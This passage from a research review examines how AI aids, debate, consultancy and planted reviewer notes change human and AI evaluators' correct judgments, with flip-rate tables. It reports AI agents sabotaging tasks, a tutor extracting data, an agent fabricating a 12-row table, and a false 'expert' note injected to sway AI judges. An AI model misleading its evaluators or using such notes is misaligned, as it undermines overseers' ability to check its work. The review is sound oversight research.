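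The idea that evidence is safer than explanation predates this study. A 2023 paper by Si and colleagues states in its title that language models help people verify truthfulness "except when they are convincingly wrong". Jain and colleagues credit it with finding that retrieved passages avoided over-reliance in general fact-checking. The DeepMind result extends this finding to sentences that had already proved difficult for an AI.

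Supporting evidence can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 pairs of answers that physicians gave with and without a language model. When the model's advice was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted it 77% of the time if it had a supporting citation and 34% of the time if it had none. When the advice was wrong, physicians who had been right gave up their answers 65% of the time with a citation and 8% without. The physicians seem to have treated a citation as a reason to believe the answer even when it was wrong, although the questions with citations may have differed in other ways that explain part of the gap.

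People may also skip the evidence when they are given a summary of it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two source documents available on the same screen. Of the people who saw only a verdict and a confidence score, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also got a written explanation.

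Even so, the explanations didn't significantly change how often people used a wrong verdict, which was 35.7% of the time overall. This seems to conflict with the DeepMind result, but the tasks were different. Warren and colleagues asked people whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, so someone with doubts didn't have to settle the question. Nobody judged the claims without seeing a verdict, so the 35.7% doesn't show how many correct judgments the AI overturned.

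AI hints can mislead people even when they don't include a verdict. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is a commentary by researchers who tested an AI warning tool on 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses. One version of the tool only highlighted relevant data in a patient's record. Like the version that predicted an emergency, it improved judgments when the AI was right and made them worse when the AI was misleading, but the effect was weaker. Highlighting directs readers' attention, so they may miss something elsewhere.

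Giving people reasoning along with a verdict doesn't always make them worse at spotting AI mistakes, either. On questions from a law school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model led to the most agreement with the AI's right answers (89.2%) and the best recovery from its wrong ones (47.5%) of any support tested, though people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. The results could differ from the DeepMind study's because a test-taker can check an argument against the passage on the page, while an argument about a factual claim may depend on sources the reader hasn't seen.

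Some experiments can't show whether wrong advice lowers people's accuracy because the AI never gives wrong advice. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people's accuracy on factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read an AI's response, but the AI was right every time.

### Code review

Checking code is one of the most common kinds of AI oversight, but experiments on it tend to report agreement or the number of faults found, and neither reveals flips. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, asked 34 people to accept or reject real code changes after seeing an AI's recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation, some also got review comments, and some got comments plus explanations attached to particular lines. (Each person tried all three versions.)

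Participants trusted the fullest version most, but they agreed with the AI most often (89% of the time) when they saw comments without the line-by-line explanations. The extra detail may have prompted them to question the AI. But every version included a recommendation, so the experiment has no unaided judgments for comparison.

Counting the faults evaluators find can also hide the ones an aid made them miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers worked with reviews written by a language model. The reviews shifted the developers' attention and helped them find a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones. The developers may still have missed some serious problems they would have caught alone and found others instead. Researchers could check for this by listing which faults each group caught.

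### Practice changes the result

The DeepMind study got its best result by combining routing with evidence. People used evidence to judge the 280 doubtful sentences, the AI judged the rest, and together they were right 91.3% of the time. Accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the doubtful sentences went to unaided people.

Part of that advantage may have come from practice. The researchers opened the evidence round to people who had taken part before, but compared it with unaided ratings from the first round. They later ran another wave in which the raters, including the unaided ones, had more experience:

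| Who judged the 280 doubtful sentences | Earlier rounds, whole system | Practiced raters, whole system |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| People without an aid | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| People with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Not tested | 88.9% |

When both groups were practiced raters, evidence added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. The full output with a confidence score was now harmful overall. On the doubtful sentences, practiced raters were right 74.1% of the time alone and 70.0% with the full output. Without the confidence score, the loss was smaller and not significant.

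The raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 67.3%. That rise alone can turn a small net gain into a loss, even if both flip rates stay the same, so the raters need not have become easier to mislead. However, people could take part in more than one condition in the later wave, so what they learned in one may have affected their answers in another.

Later research also shows that experience with a task doesn't necessarily teach people when to distrust an assistant, and that they may need to see the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI, and then answered again. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of bad advice persuaded them 21% of the time, and one with a record of good advice persuaded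 them 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI with the bad record persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one with the good record 38%.

These are rates of persuasion, not harmful flip rates, and the participants weren't checking AI output. But Jones and colleagues note that timely feedback is often unavailable, which is also a problem in oversight. A company that already knew which of an AI's answers were right would have little need for raters. To provide some feedback, a company could still mix in sentences with known labels and tell raters how they did on those.

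### How many human judgments are worth protecting?

Even the system with 91.3% accuracy got about 167 sentences wrong. Roughly 125 of those were among the 1,638 that the AI judged alone. No rater saw those 1,638 sentences, so no aid could have misled a rater about them. But if a person would have caught some of the mistakes, the protocol lost those correct judgments, as it would have if an aid had talked the person out of them.

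How much a person can add depends on how often the AI is wrong and the person is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured this on a much wider range of work, using 1,886 items from nine sources, including factual questions, long reading passages, graduate-level science, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. After dropping one source that was too easy for the AI, the researchers compared GPT-5-mini with the majority vote of about three people per item. On the test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the majority vote right on only 8.9% of items.

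Put together, those figures give approximately this picture:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 41% | 28% |
| AI wrong | 9% | 22% |

About four-fifths of the correct human judgments were on items the AI also got right. If an aid leads people to abandon some of these, the system loses nothing as long as it can still use the AI's answer. The remaining fifth are the reason to involve people at all. The AI is wrong on all of them, so an aid that shows the AI's verdict will always push people the wrong way. An overall harmful flip rate combines both kinds, so it could look low even if the aid reversed most of the judgments that only people got right.

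The small region also limits how much protecting human judgments can help. A perfect router that always picked whichever side was right would reach about 78%. The best real router reached 69.3%, only 0.4 points above the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance. On these items, finding the cases where people are right would help much more than improving the aid for cases that are never sent to them.

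In the DeepMind study, the overall effect was similarly small. The assistant was wrong on about 111 of the 280 doubtful sentences. A typical rater would judge 68 of those 111 correctly without help, 71 with evidence, and 50 with reasoning and verdicts. The gap between the two aids is 21 sentences, or about 1% of the full set. How much that matters depends on the content of those sentences.

People also have more to add on some tasks than the average suggests. On SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent does a legitimate job and sometimes secretly carries out sabotage, the people and the AI disagreed on about 60% of items. People were better at noticing familiar signs of fraud, while the AI was better at catching sabotage hidden in routine operations. In another set, Hidden Agenda, people caught attempts by an AI tutor to extract personal information, which GPT-5-mini missed,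 and GPT-5-mini caught suspicious links that people missed.

Confidence-based routing failed on these tasks. On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so the cases where human judgment would be most useful were among the hardest to identify.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also tested aids on items where the AI had low confidence. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test items, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came when the AI's main answer was right:

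| AI's main answer | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with two suggested answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (not significant) |

The researchers call this pattern overreliance. When the main answer in an AI suggestion was wrong, people adopted the suggestion 61% of the time. Their average accuracy on those items didn't fall, but it had little room to fall, since unaided people were right on fewer than one in five.

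The study comes closer to counting flips when it compares majority votes item by item. Across 191 low-confidence items, it found 15 where the unaided majority was right, both suggestions were wrong, and the aided majority was wrong. It found 24 where a right suggestion corrected the majority. Eight of the 15 losses were on factual questions that people could look up. Others involved subjective judgments, such as interpreting a cartoon's humor, where people may have had an advantage over the AI but trusted it anyway. Different people voted in each condition, so some of these reversals are probably noise.

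The other aid broke each question into smaller ones, asked people for help where the AI was unsure, and let the AI combine the results into a final answer. Unaided majorities were right on nine of the 17 deception transcripts in the test, but this method's final answer was wrong on all 17. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini turned this transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None were about the tutor's honesty, so the method reached the wrong answer without anyone having to be persuaded that the tutor was honest.

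## Do two-sided arguments or a committed first answer protect correct judgments?

An evaluator who reads only a case for the wrong answer has to think of the opposing case alone. Two proposed protections are to show an argument for each answer and to make the evaluator answer, or at least think, before the aid appears. In recent experiments with human judges, two-sided arguments led to far fewer harmful flips than one-sided ones and kept most of the helpful flips, although the usual comparison overstates their advantage. There is much less evidence for answering first, and it reveals little about the corrections that people miss when they stick to their first answer.

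### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. One debater argues that a 1973 ban on supersonic flights over US territory held back a real market, and points to Concorde. The other argues that the government only funded exploratory research, which showed that such aircraft weren't viable. The debaters then reply to each other over several rounds.

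Debate rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the honest debater should usually win. But it also gives a judge who would have been right alone a capable case for the wrong answer, which could talk them out of a correct judgment.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the advisers could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak AI models as judges and found that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently make them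 more accurate than answering directly. All three studies measured judges' final accuracy, not how many correct answers they gave up.

Two newer experiments recorded people's answers before and after. Carro and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as the first images of a black hole. Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and others questioned a single consultant. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 896 sessions, half with two GPT-4o debaters and half with one GPT-4o consultant. The percentages in the two papers imply these counts:

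| Experiment | Aid | Accuracy before and after | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 16 of 39 (41.0%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 4 of 38 (10.5%) | 19 of 54 (35.2%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 85 of 275 (30.9%) | 79 of 173 (45.7%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 43 of 283 (15.2%) | 74 of 165 (44.8%) |

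In both experiments, the harmful flip rate was much lower with debate than with consultancy, while the helpful flip rate was only slightly lower. If debate had just made people more stubborn, both rates should have dropped substantially.

The accuracy figures alone would have hidden most of the changes in people's answers. In the first experiment, consultancy lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, a net loss of two correct answers, but 34 of the 80 people changed their minds. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

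Four harmful flips among 38 correct judgments are too few to give a reliable rate. Carro and colleagues also showed debates to two other groups, who then discussed the question with other people or with AI models. Before those discussions, one group had lost 7 of its 66 correct judgments (10.6%) and the other 14 of 53 (26.4%). The three groups together lost 16%, close to the rate in the COVID-19 experiment.

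Neither experiment had a control group that answered twice without an aid, so the flips include some ordinary wavering. Carro and colleagues' judges questioned the consultant but only read the debate, so the two aids differed in more than the number of sides.

The benefit of debate may also depend on who is judging. Rahman and colleagues recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and skeptical views about COVID-19. Those with mainstream views lost 36% of their correct judgments with a consultant and 13% with a debate. Skeptics lost 25% with a consultant and 17% with a debate, a difference that could be due to chance. In the DeepMind study of AI-written sentences, debate made no significant difference.

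Discussing the debates afterwards in small groups didn't help the 127 of Carro and colleagues' judges who did so. Seven gave up a correct answer and six switched to one. The judges' confidence rose again after the discussions.

### The trouble with a consultant who is wrong half the time

Consultancy overstates the losses from an ordinary AI assistant, which is usually wrong less often than the consultant. Rahman and colleagues' results can be used to estimate the size of the overstatement. People who started out right gave up 71 of 140 correct judgments (51%) when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 14 of 135 (10%) when it argued for the right one. Among people who started out wrong, 75% corrected themselves when the consultant argued for the right answer, and 19% did so when it argued for the wrong one.

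If people kept responding in the same way, a more reliable consultant would produce results like these, starting from 61.4% accuracy:

| Aid | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant wrong half the time | 31% | 47% | 61% |
| Consultant wrong a quarter of the time | 20% | 61% | 72% |
| Consultant wrong a tenth of the time | 14% | 69% | 79% |
| Debate | 15% | 45% | 69% |

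A consultant that is wrong 10% of the time would cause about as many harmful flips as debate and a much larger number of helpful ones. On these figures, debate gives higher final accuracy only if the consultant is wrong more than about 31% of the time.

The calculation is probably kind to the consultant, because it assumes that people would check a more reliable adviser just as carefully.

Supporters of debate can also reply that oversight has to work even if an AI is trying to mislead its evaluators, and that such an AI could build up a good record and then lie when it mattered. On this view, a consultant that is wrong half the time is a stress test of how people respond to a capable argument for a false answer. It isn't meant to predict losses in ordinary use.

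Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers shouldn't rank these protocols by the judge's accuracy. They imagine a protocol in which the AI is free to choose its answer and the judge always believes it. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the judge would also be 90% accurate, without providing any oversight.

They propose a measure called the agent score difference, which captures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

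agent score difference = log(*p*ₜ) − log(*p*ᶠ)

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and *p*ᶠ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the AI argues for that one instead. In the worked example, the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The difference in log probabilities is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29.

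The two probabilities come from different conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. A judge who believes everything gives both a 1, so the score is zero and the AI gains nothing by being honest. In a debate where both sides speak at once, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side is honest, so a judge who gives the true answer 0.8 must give the false one 0.2, and the score is about 1.39.

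Rahman and colleagues' consultancy results almost exactly match the worked example. People ended up siding with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. If those shares are treated as probabilities, the score is 0.29, compared with 0.85 for debate.

The measure is useful for choosing a protocol to train an AI with, since training rewards the AI for answers the judge believes. It also doesn't require guessing how often a consultant will be wrong. But the formula leaves out the judge's unaided judgment, so it can't be used to count harmful flips. A judge who assigns a false answer a probability of 0.6 after hearing the case for it may have believed it before.

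### When people know the model's own answer

In ordinary use, the AI argues for whatever answer it thinks is right, not one assigned to it. Researchers call this open consultancy. The evaluator also knows that the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to protect correct judgments in this more realistic setting.

Their first study gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question. Two were about law, one about medicine and one about the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose questions so that GPT-3.5's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. Before the conversation, half of them also read two short arguments by the model, one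 for each answer, which amounts to a single-turn debate.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that people would have scored by copying the model's answers. People who had read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved.

On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often. If the whole four-point gap came from that quarter of the questions, the arguments raised accuracy on them by about 16 points. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss on the questions the model got right. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

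The arguments seem to have worked by making people more cautious in general. After talking to the model, people who had read both arguments raised their odds on the model's answer about threefold, while the others raised theirs about fivefold. The model is right three times in four, so some of that caution is misplaced. People who had read the arguments also gave probabilities further from the truth on average.

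Questioning a model can expose its mistakes even without a debate, though perhaps only for now. The model's original answer was wrong on 192 questions, and participants got 72 of them right. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in what the model said, worked out the answer from information it gave them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that a model with consistent false beliefs, or one that was good at deceiving people, would leave fewer contradictions to find.

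Outside research ought to be a better check, because it doesn't depend on the model. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, gave another probability, searched the web for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

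People were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, after searching than before. This happened even among a later batch of participants who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People may have found support for one of the explanation's claims and taken it as support for the conclusion.

One of their examples shows how this could happen. GPT-4 had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry," and its explanation made several claims about individual words and phrases. A person who looked up one word and found that GPT-4 had translated it correctly might reasonably trust the rest of the explanation, even though getting one word right doesn't show which translation is correct.

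The lists of research questions didn't help. People who had one were right 73% of the time, and those without one were right 74% of the time. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction, so better guidance might have worked.

These results show people growing surer of wrong answers, which is different from giving up correct ones. Freelancers in the group without the list initially gave the correct answer an average probability of only about 53%, so they had few firm correct judgments to lose. Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. That could mean GPT-4 made little difference, or that it corrected about as many people as it misled. Ten people are too few to tell which, especially since their scores ranged from 50% to 90% and the researchers didn't assign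 them at random.

In *Confirmation Bias*, the later conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) caution that their failure to find an overall benefit applies only to the simple protocols they tested. They still set a higher standard for debate. In 2025, they knew of no published experiment in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

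### Weighing the options without a recommendation

An AI can also give arguments for several answers without recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. For each illegal post, they had to pick the part of German law it broke. One group used an AI tool that highlighted a single legal provision and gave a short reason. Another used a version that listed points for and against several provisions without highlighting any. A third group worked without AI.

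Everyone with an AI tool saw one illegal post on which the tool was right and one on which it was wrong. On the latter, the for-and-against version still favored the same incorrect provision by giving stronger arguments for it, so people had to resist a biased list to answer correctly.

| Tool | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
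| Points for and against each option | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong is statistically clear. It was greatest when the AI favored a provision close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. People tended to reject irrelevant suggestions with either tool, so the advantage there was much smaller.

The 4.7-point disadvantage when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a true disadvantage of up to about 13 points. If the true disadvantage is 4.7 points, the for-and-against version gives higher overall accuracy whenever the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. If it is 13 points, the AI would have to be wrong nearly a third of the time. When the AI was right, the for-and-against version was also slower, with a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204.

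Nobody gave an answer before seeing the tool, so the 28 points may combine protected correct judgments with corrected mistakes. The safer tool also added opposing arguments and removed the highlighted answer at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and removing the answer might have been enough.

Choosing a better provision did not make people more measured in the action they requested. When the AI favored an overly broad provision, 92% of people using the for-and-against version asked for severe action, such as removing the post, compared with 81% of those who saw a recommendation. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that weighing the options reduced overreaction.

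### Answering before the aid appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice, such as a delay, a button they must press to see the advice, or a required first answer. In the best-known study of the idea, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) conclude in their title that these functions "can reduce overreliance on AI." Sekwenz and colleagues cite it among work suggesting that interfaces that slow people down may reduce harmful reliance, though such interfaces often take more effort and are harder to use.

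Someone who has just committed to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad, so an overseer needs to know more than whether over-reliance fell.

Under the net-gain equation, halving both the harmful and helpful flip rates also halves the net gain. Suppose an evaluator is right 80% of the time alone, and an aid has a harmful flip rate of 10% and a helpful flip rate of 50%. In 100 cases, the aid turns eight correct judgments wrong and corrects ten mistakes, for a net gain of two. If answering first halves both rates, the aid turns four correct judgments wrong and corrects five mistakes, so the net gain drops to one.

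This holds for any aid that helps on average. If answering first reduces both flip rates by the same proportion, it shrinks the net gain by that proportion too. To raise accuracy, it has to save more correct judgments than it forgoes in corrections:

*a* × (fall in harmful flip rate) > (1 − *a*) × (fall in helpful flip rate)

For an evaluator who is right 80% of the time, lowering the harmful flip rate by one percentage point offsets a four-point drop in the helpful flip rate. Answering first therefore suits evaluators who are usually right, provided that missing a correction is no worse than losing a correct judgment.

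The experiments on debate and consultancy show that a first answer is not enough protection on its own. Everyone answered before hearing from the AI, and those who then faced a consultant still abandoned 31% to 44% of their correct judgments. They might have abandoned even more if they hadn't answered first, but the experiments can't show how much answering first helped because every group did it.

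Rahman and colleagues offer an indirect clue, because they asked people how confident they were in their first answers. Here are the flip rates for people with low confidence (below 40 out of 100) and high confidence (above 70):

| Aid | Initial confidence | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Low | 40.7% | 53.6% |
| Consultancy | High | 26.7% | 41.9% |
| Debate | Low | 11.8% | 61.5% |
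| Debate | High | 13.1% | 33.3% |

Confident people lost fewer correct judgments than less confident people when they heard from a consultant, but they also accepted fewer corrections. When they heard a debate, they accepted far fewer corrections and didn't lose fewer correct judgments. If making people commit to an answer has the same effect as confidence, it might help against one-sided advice but do more harm than good when people already hear both sides. That assumption may well be wrong, because nobody assigned people their level of confidence, and the confident ones may have been judging different claims.

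The work people do before giving a first answer probably matters more than giving it. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, freelancers moved a slider to record a first answer before they saw GPT-4's, but most had little idea what the correct answer was. Someone who guesses at a Lojban translation has no reason to defend the guess. The freelancers did their 20 minutes of research only after they saw GPT-4's answer, when it was easiest to look for evidence supporting it. Doing the research first might have given them an answer worth protecting, but the study didn't test that order with people who later saw GPT-4's answer.

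Some people may already use a simple version of this protection by keeping their own answer when they know it and otherwise going with the AI's. This could partly explain an early success for human oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long stories they had only five minutes to read. With its help, they scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did by themselves. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people had drawn out reliable information by questioning the assistant and checking its answers for consistency.

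Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations and found a different pattern on the exam questions, where conversations that led to a right answer averaged 4.5 messages from the person and those that led to a wrong answer averaged 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the right answers, longer conversations should have led to them more often. Recchia and colleagues think many people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the assistant.

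The message counts don't prove this, since people probably ask more about questions they find hard and also get more of those wrong. But if the explanation is right, the method protects only what people know and the AI doesn't. As models learn more, people will have less of that knowledge, and the method will come closer to simply agreeing with the AI. This explanation can't fully account for the earlier result, though, because on the story questions the length of the conversation had no clear link to accuracy, and people with the assistant still beat the assistant alone.

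## How often are AI judges talked out of correct verdicts?

AI models now check a large share of other models' work. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that compare competing systems, supply the reward signal in training, and pick the best of several answers before a user sees any. If such a judge is talked out of a correct verdict, the mistake can end up in a ranking or in the next model's training. AI judges are also the easiest evaluators to study, since an experimenter can rerun them with and without an aid and count the verdicts that change.

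### A note from an earlier reviewer

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, each AI judge received the full record of an AI agent's attempt at a task, such as sorting files, updating a database or fixing a software bug. The judge also had tools for inspecting the result, so it could run the code, query the database or look up a claim on the web. Automated checks provided the ground truth. Four models judged about 980 attempts from five datasets, three times each, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

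They then ran every judge three more times with one extra sentence in its instructions. In that sentence, they claimed without evidence that an expert had already reviewed the attempt and confidently reached the opposite verdict from the judge's own.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
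| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |

The paper's headline figure is that the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, which is close to the overall rate for Opus. Rates on individual datasets ranged from 3% to 77%, though the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts.

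Opus was the most accurate of the four judges without the note, when all four were within six points of one another, and the least accurate with it. Someone who chose a judge by its unaided accuracy would therefore have picked the one that was easiest to mislead.

Some of these flips are probably noise. The experiment didn't measure how often verdicts change without a note, and because the note always opposed the first verdict, any random change counted as giving in to it. This matters most for a weaker version of the note, in which a reviewer admits to having only glanced at the work. That version flipped 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note. Noise would affect both versions, so it can't explain the gap.

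The judges were usually easier to talk into rejecting good work than into accepting bad work. On four of the five datasets, a note claiming failure overturned between 28% and 61% of correct approvals, while a note claiming success overturned between 5% and 34% of correct rejections. The pattern reversed on the bug-fixing dataset, where notes claiming failure overturned 21% of correct approvals and notes claiming success overturned 36% of correct rejections. The researchers suspect that passing tests in the agent's own record made those attempts harder to reject.

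### What the judges did before changing their verdicts

A judge with tools often caught a false note and then followed it anyway. Three AI models, including Opus itself, sorted the harmful flips by cause after comparing them with the same judge's runs without the note.

The most common cause was deference. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted the records, spot-checked several, and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then marked the attempt as a failure because the expert had supposedly found that the agent failed. Deference accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's. The other two judges deferred less and made more mistakes of other kinds.

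Sometimes a judge invented support for the note. One judge confirmed that nine files were in the right folders, then decided that the agent had worked in the wrong copy of the directory, although its own check had just shown otherwise.

Other judges stopped checking too soon. In one case, an agent was supposed to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees but made up a table with 12 rows instead. When the judge had no note about the work, it counted the rows in the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. When it had a note claiming that the work was complete, it made 11 checks instead of 30, never queried the real tables, and gave the work 95.

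This sorting is rough. Three people labeled 97 of the harmful flips and attributed 73% to deference, 18% to stopping early and 9% to invention. The AI models attributed 27% of the same cases to invention, so they probably undercounted the other two causes.

The harmful flip rate rose with the number of checking steps for the Claude judges and fell for the other two. But nobody assigned the number of steps. Verdicts on difficult cases probably take more steps and are also easier to overturn, so the rise doesn't show that checking does harm.

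The note could also lead to better checking. One agent claimed that a director's list of favorite films included a particular title, but the website blocked the page with the list. The judge assumed the claim was true when it didn't have the note, but with the note it found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film wasn't on it. About a third of the helpful flips came from a new check like this. In another 29%, the judge just deferred to a note that happened to be right.

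### What a warning costs

The researchers tried four safeguards on Sonnet. The simplest was a single line warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion. Another made the judge cite evidence for each requirement. A third gave it a page of rules drawn from its past mistakes, and the last ran a second pass to overturn rejections that cited no specific failure. The right-hand column below applies the break-even formula, *g*/(*g* + *h*), to the results.

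| Safeguard | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 62.5% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% | 70.6% |
| Evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | 54.3% |
| Rules from past mistakes | 8% | 13% | 61.9% |
| Second pass on rejections | 16% | 29% | 64.4% |

The warning cut the harmful flip rate by 13 points and the helpful flip rate by 18. This is a net gain for a judge that is usually right, although the paper stresses how much benefit the warning removed. Sonnet was right about three times in four, so a one-point drop in its harmful flip rate makes up for a drop of about three points in its helpful flip rate. At the rates in the table, the notes would lower its accuracy by 5.9 points without the warning and by 0.7 points with it. Asking for evidence made things worse, because it barely reduced the harmful flips and removed more than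 a third of the helpful ones.

The starting rates here, 18% and 30%, differ from the 11% and 33% calculated from the full counts for the same judge, and the paper doesn't explain why. With the full counts, the break-even point is about 75%, almost exactly Sonnet's unaided accuracy, which is why its overall score hardly changed.

These break-even figures don't show whether a company should let its judges see earlier reviews. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was right only when the judge was wrong, which for Sonnet was about a quarter of the time. A reviewer good enough to keep would usually agree with the judge, so most of its notes would not overturn a verdict.

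Suppose instead that the notes are right 90% of the time, that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, and that notes agreeing with the judge change nothing. At Sonnet's accuracy, about 7% of items would have a wrong note contradicting a right verdict, and 23% would have a right note contradicting a wrong verdict. At the rates in the table, the notes would add 5.5 points of accuracy without the warning and only 2.4 with it. The warning would improve accuracy only if the notes were right less than about 68% of the time. If the reviewer and the judge tended to make mistakes on the same items, both gains would be smaller.

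Opus followed wrong notes far more often than Sonnet, but it also accepted more corrections. If the notes were right 90% of the time, the same arithmetic with the rates from the full counts implies that Opus would gain about 11 points and Sonnet about 7.

### Challenging a verdict after the judge has given it

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested both a challenger that always disagrees and one that doesn't. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, chose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 100 prompts. The researchers then challenged the verdicts by expressing doubt, reporting that experts disagreed, or giving reasons to prefer one of the answers. Human preferences, available for 86 of the pairs, served as the ground truth.

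The judges looked very stable at first. When the researchers simply repeated the question, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and when they asked neutrally for another look, none did. The challenges had a much larger effect:

| | Challenge always favors the answer the judge rejected | Challenge favors an answer chosen without regard to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reversed, all challenges | 49% | 19.4% |
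| Verdicts reversed, appeal to experts | 74% | 31.7% |
| Agreement with people before | 67% | 63.7% |
| Agreement with people after appeal to experts | 48% | 60.5% |
| Fall in agreement | 19.8 points | 3.3 points |

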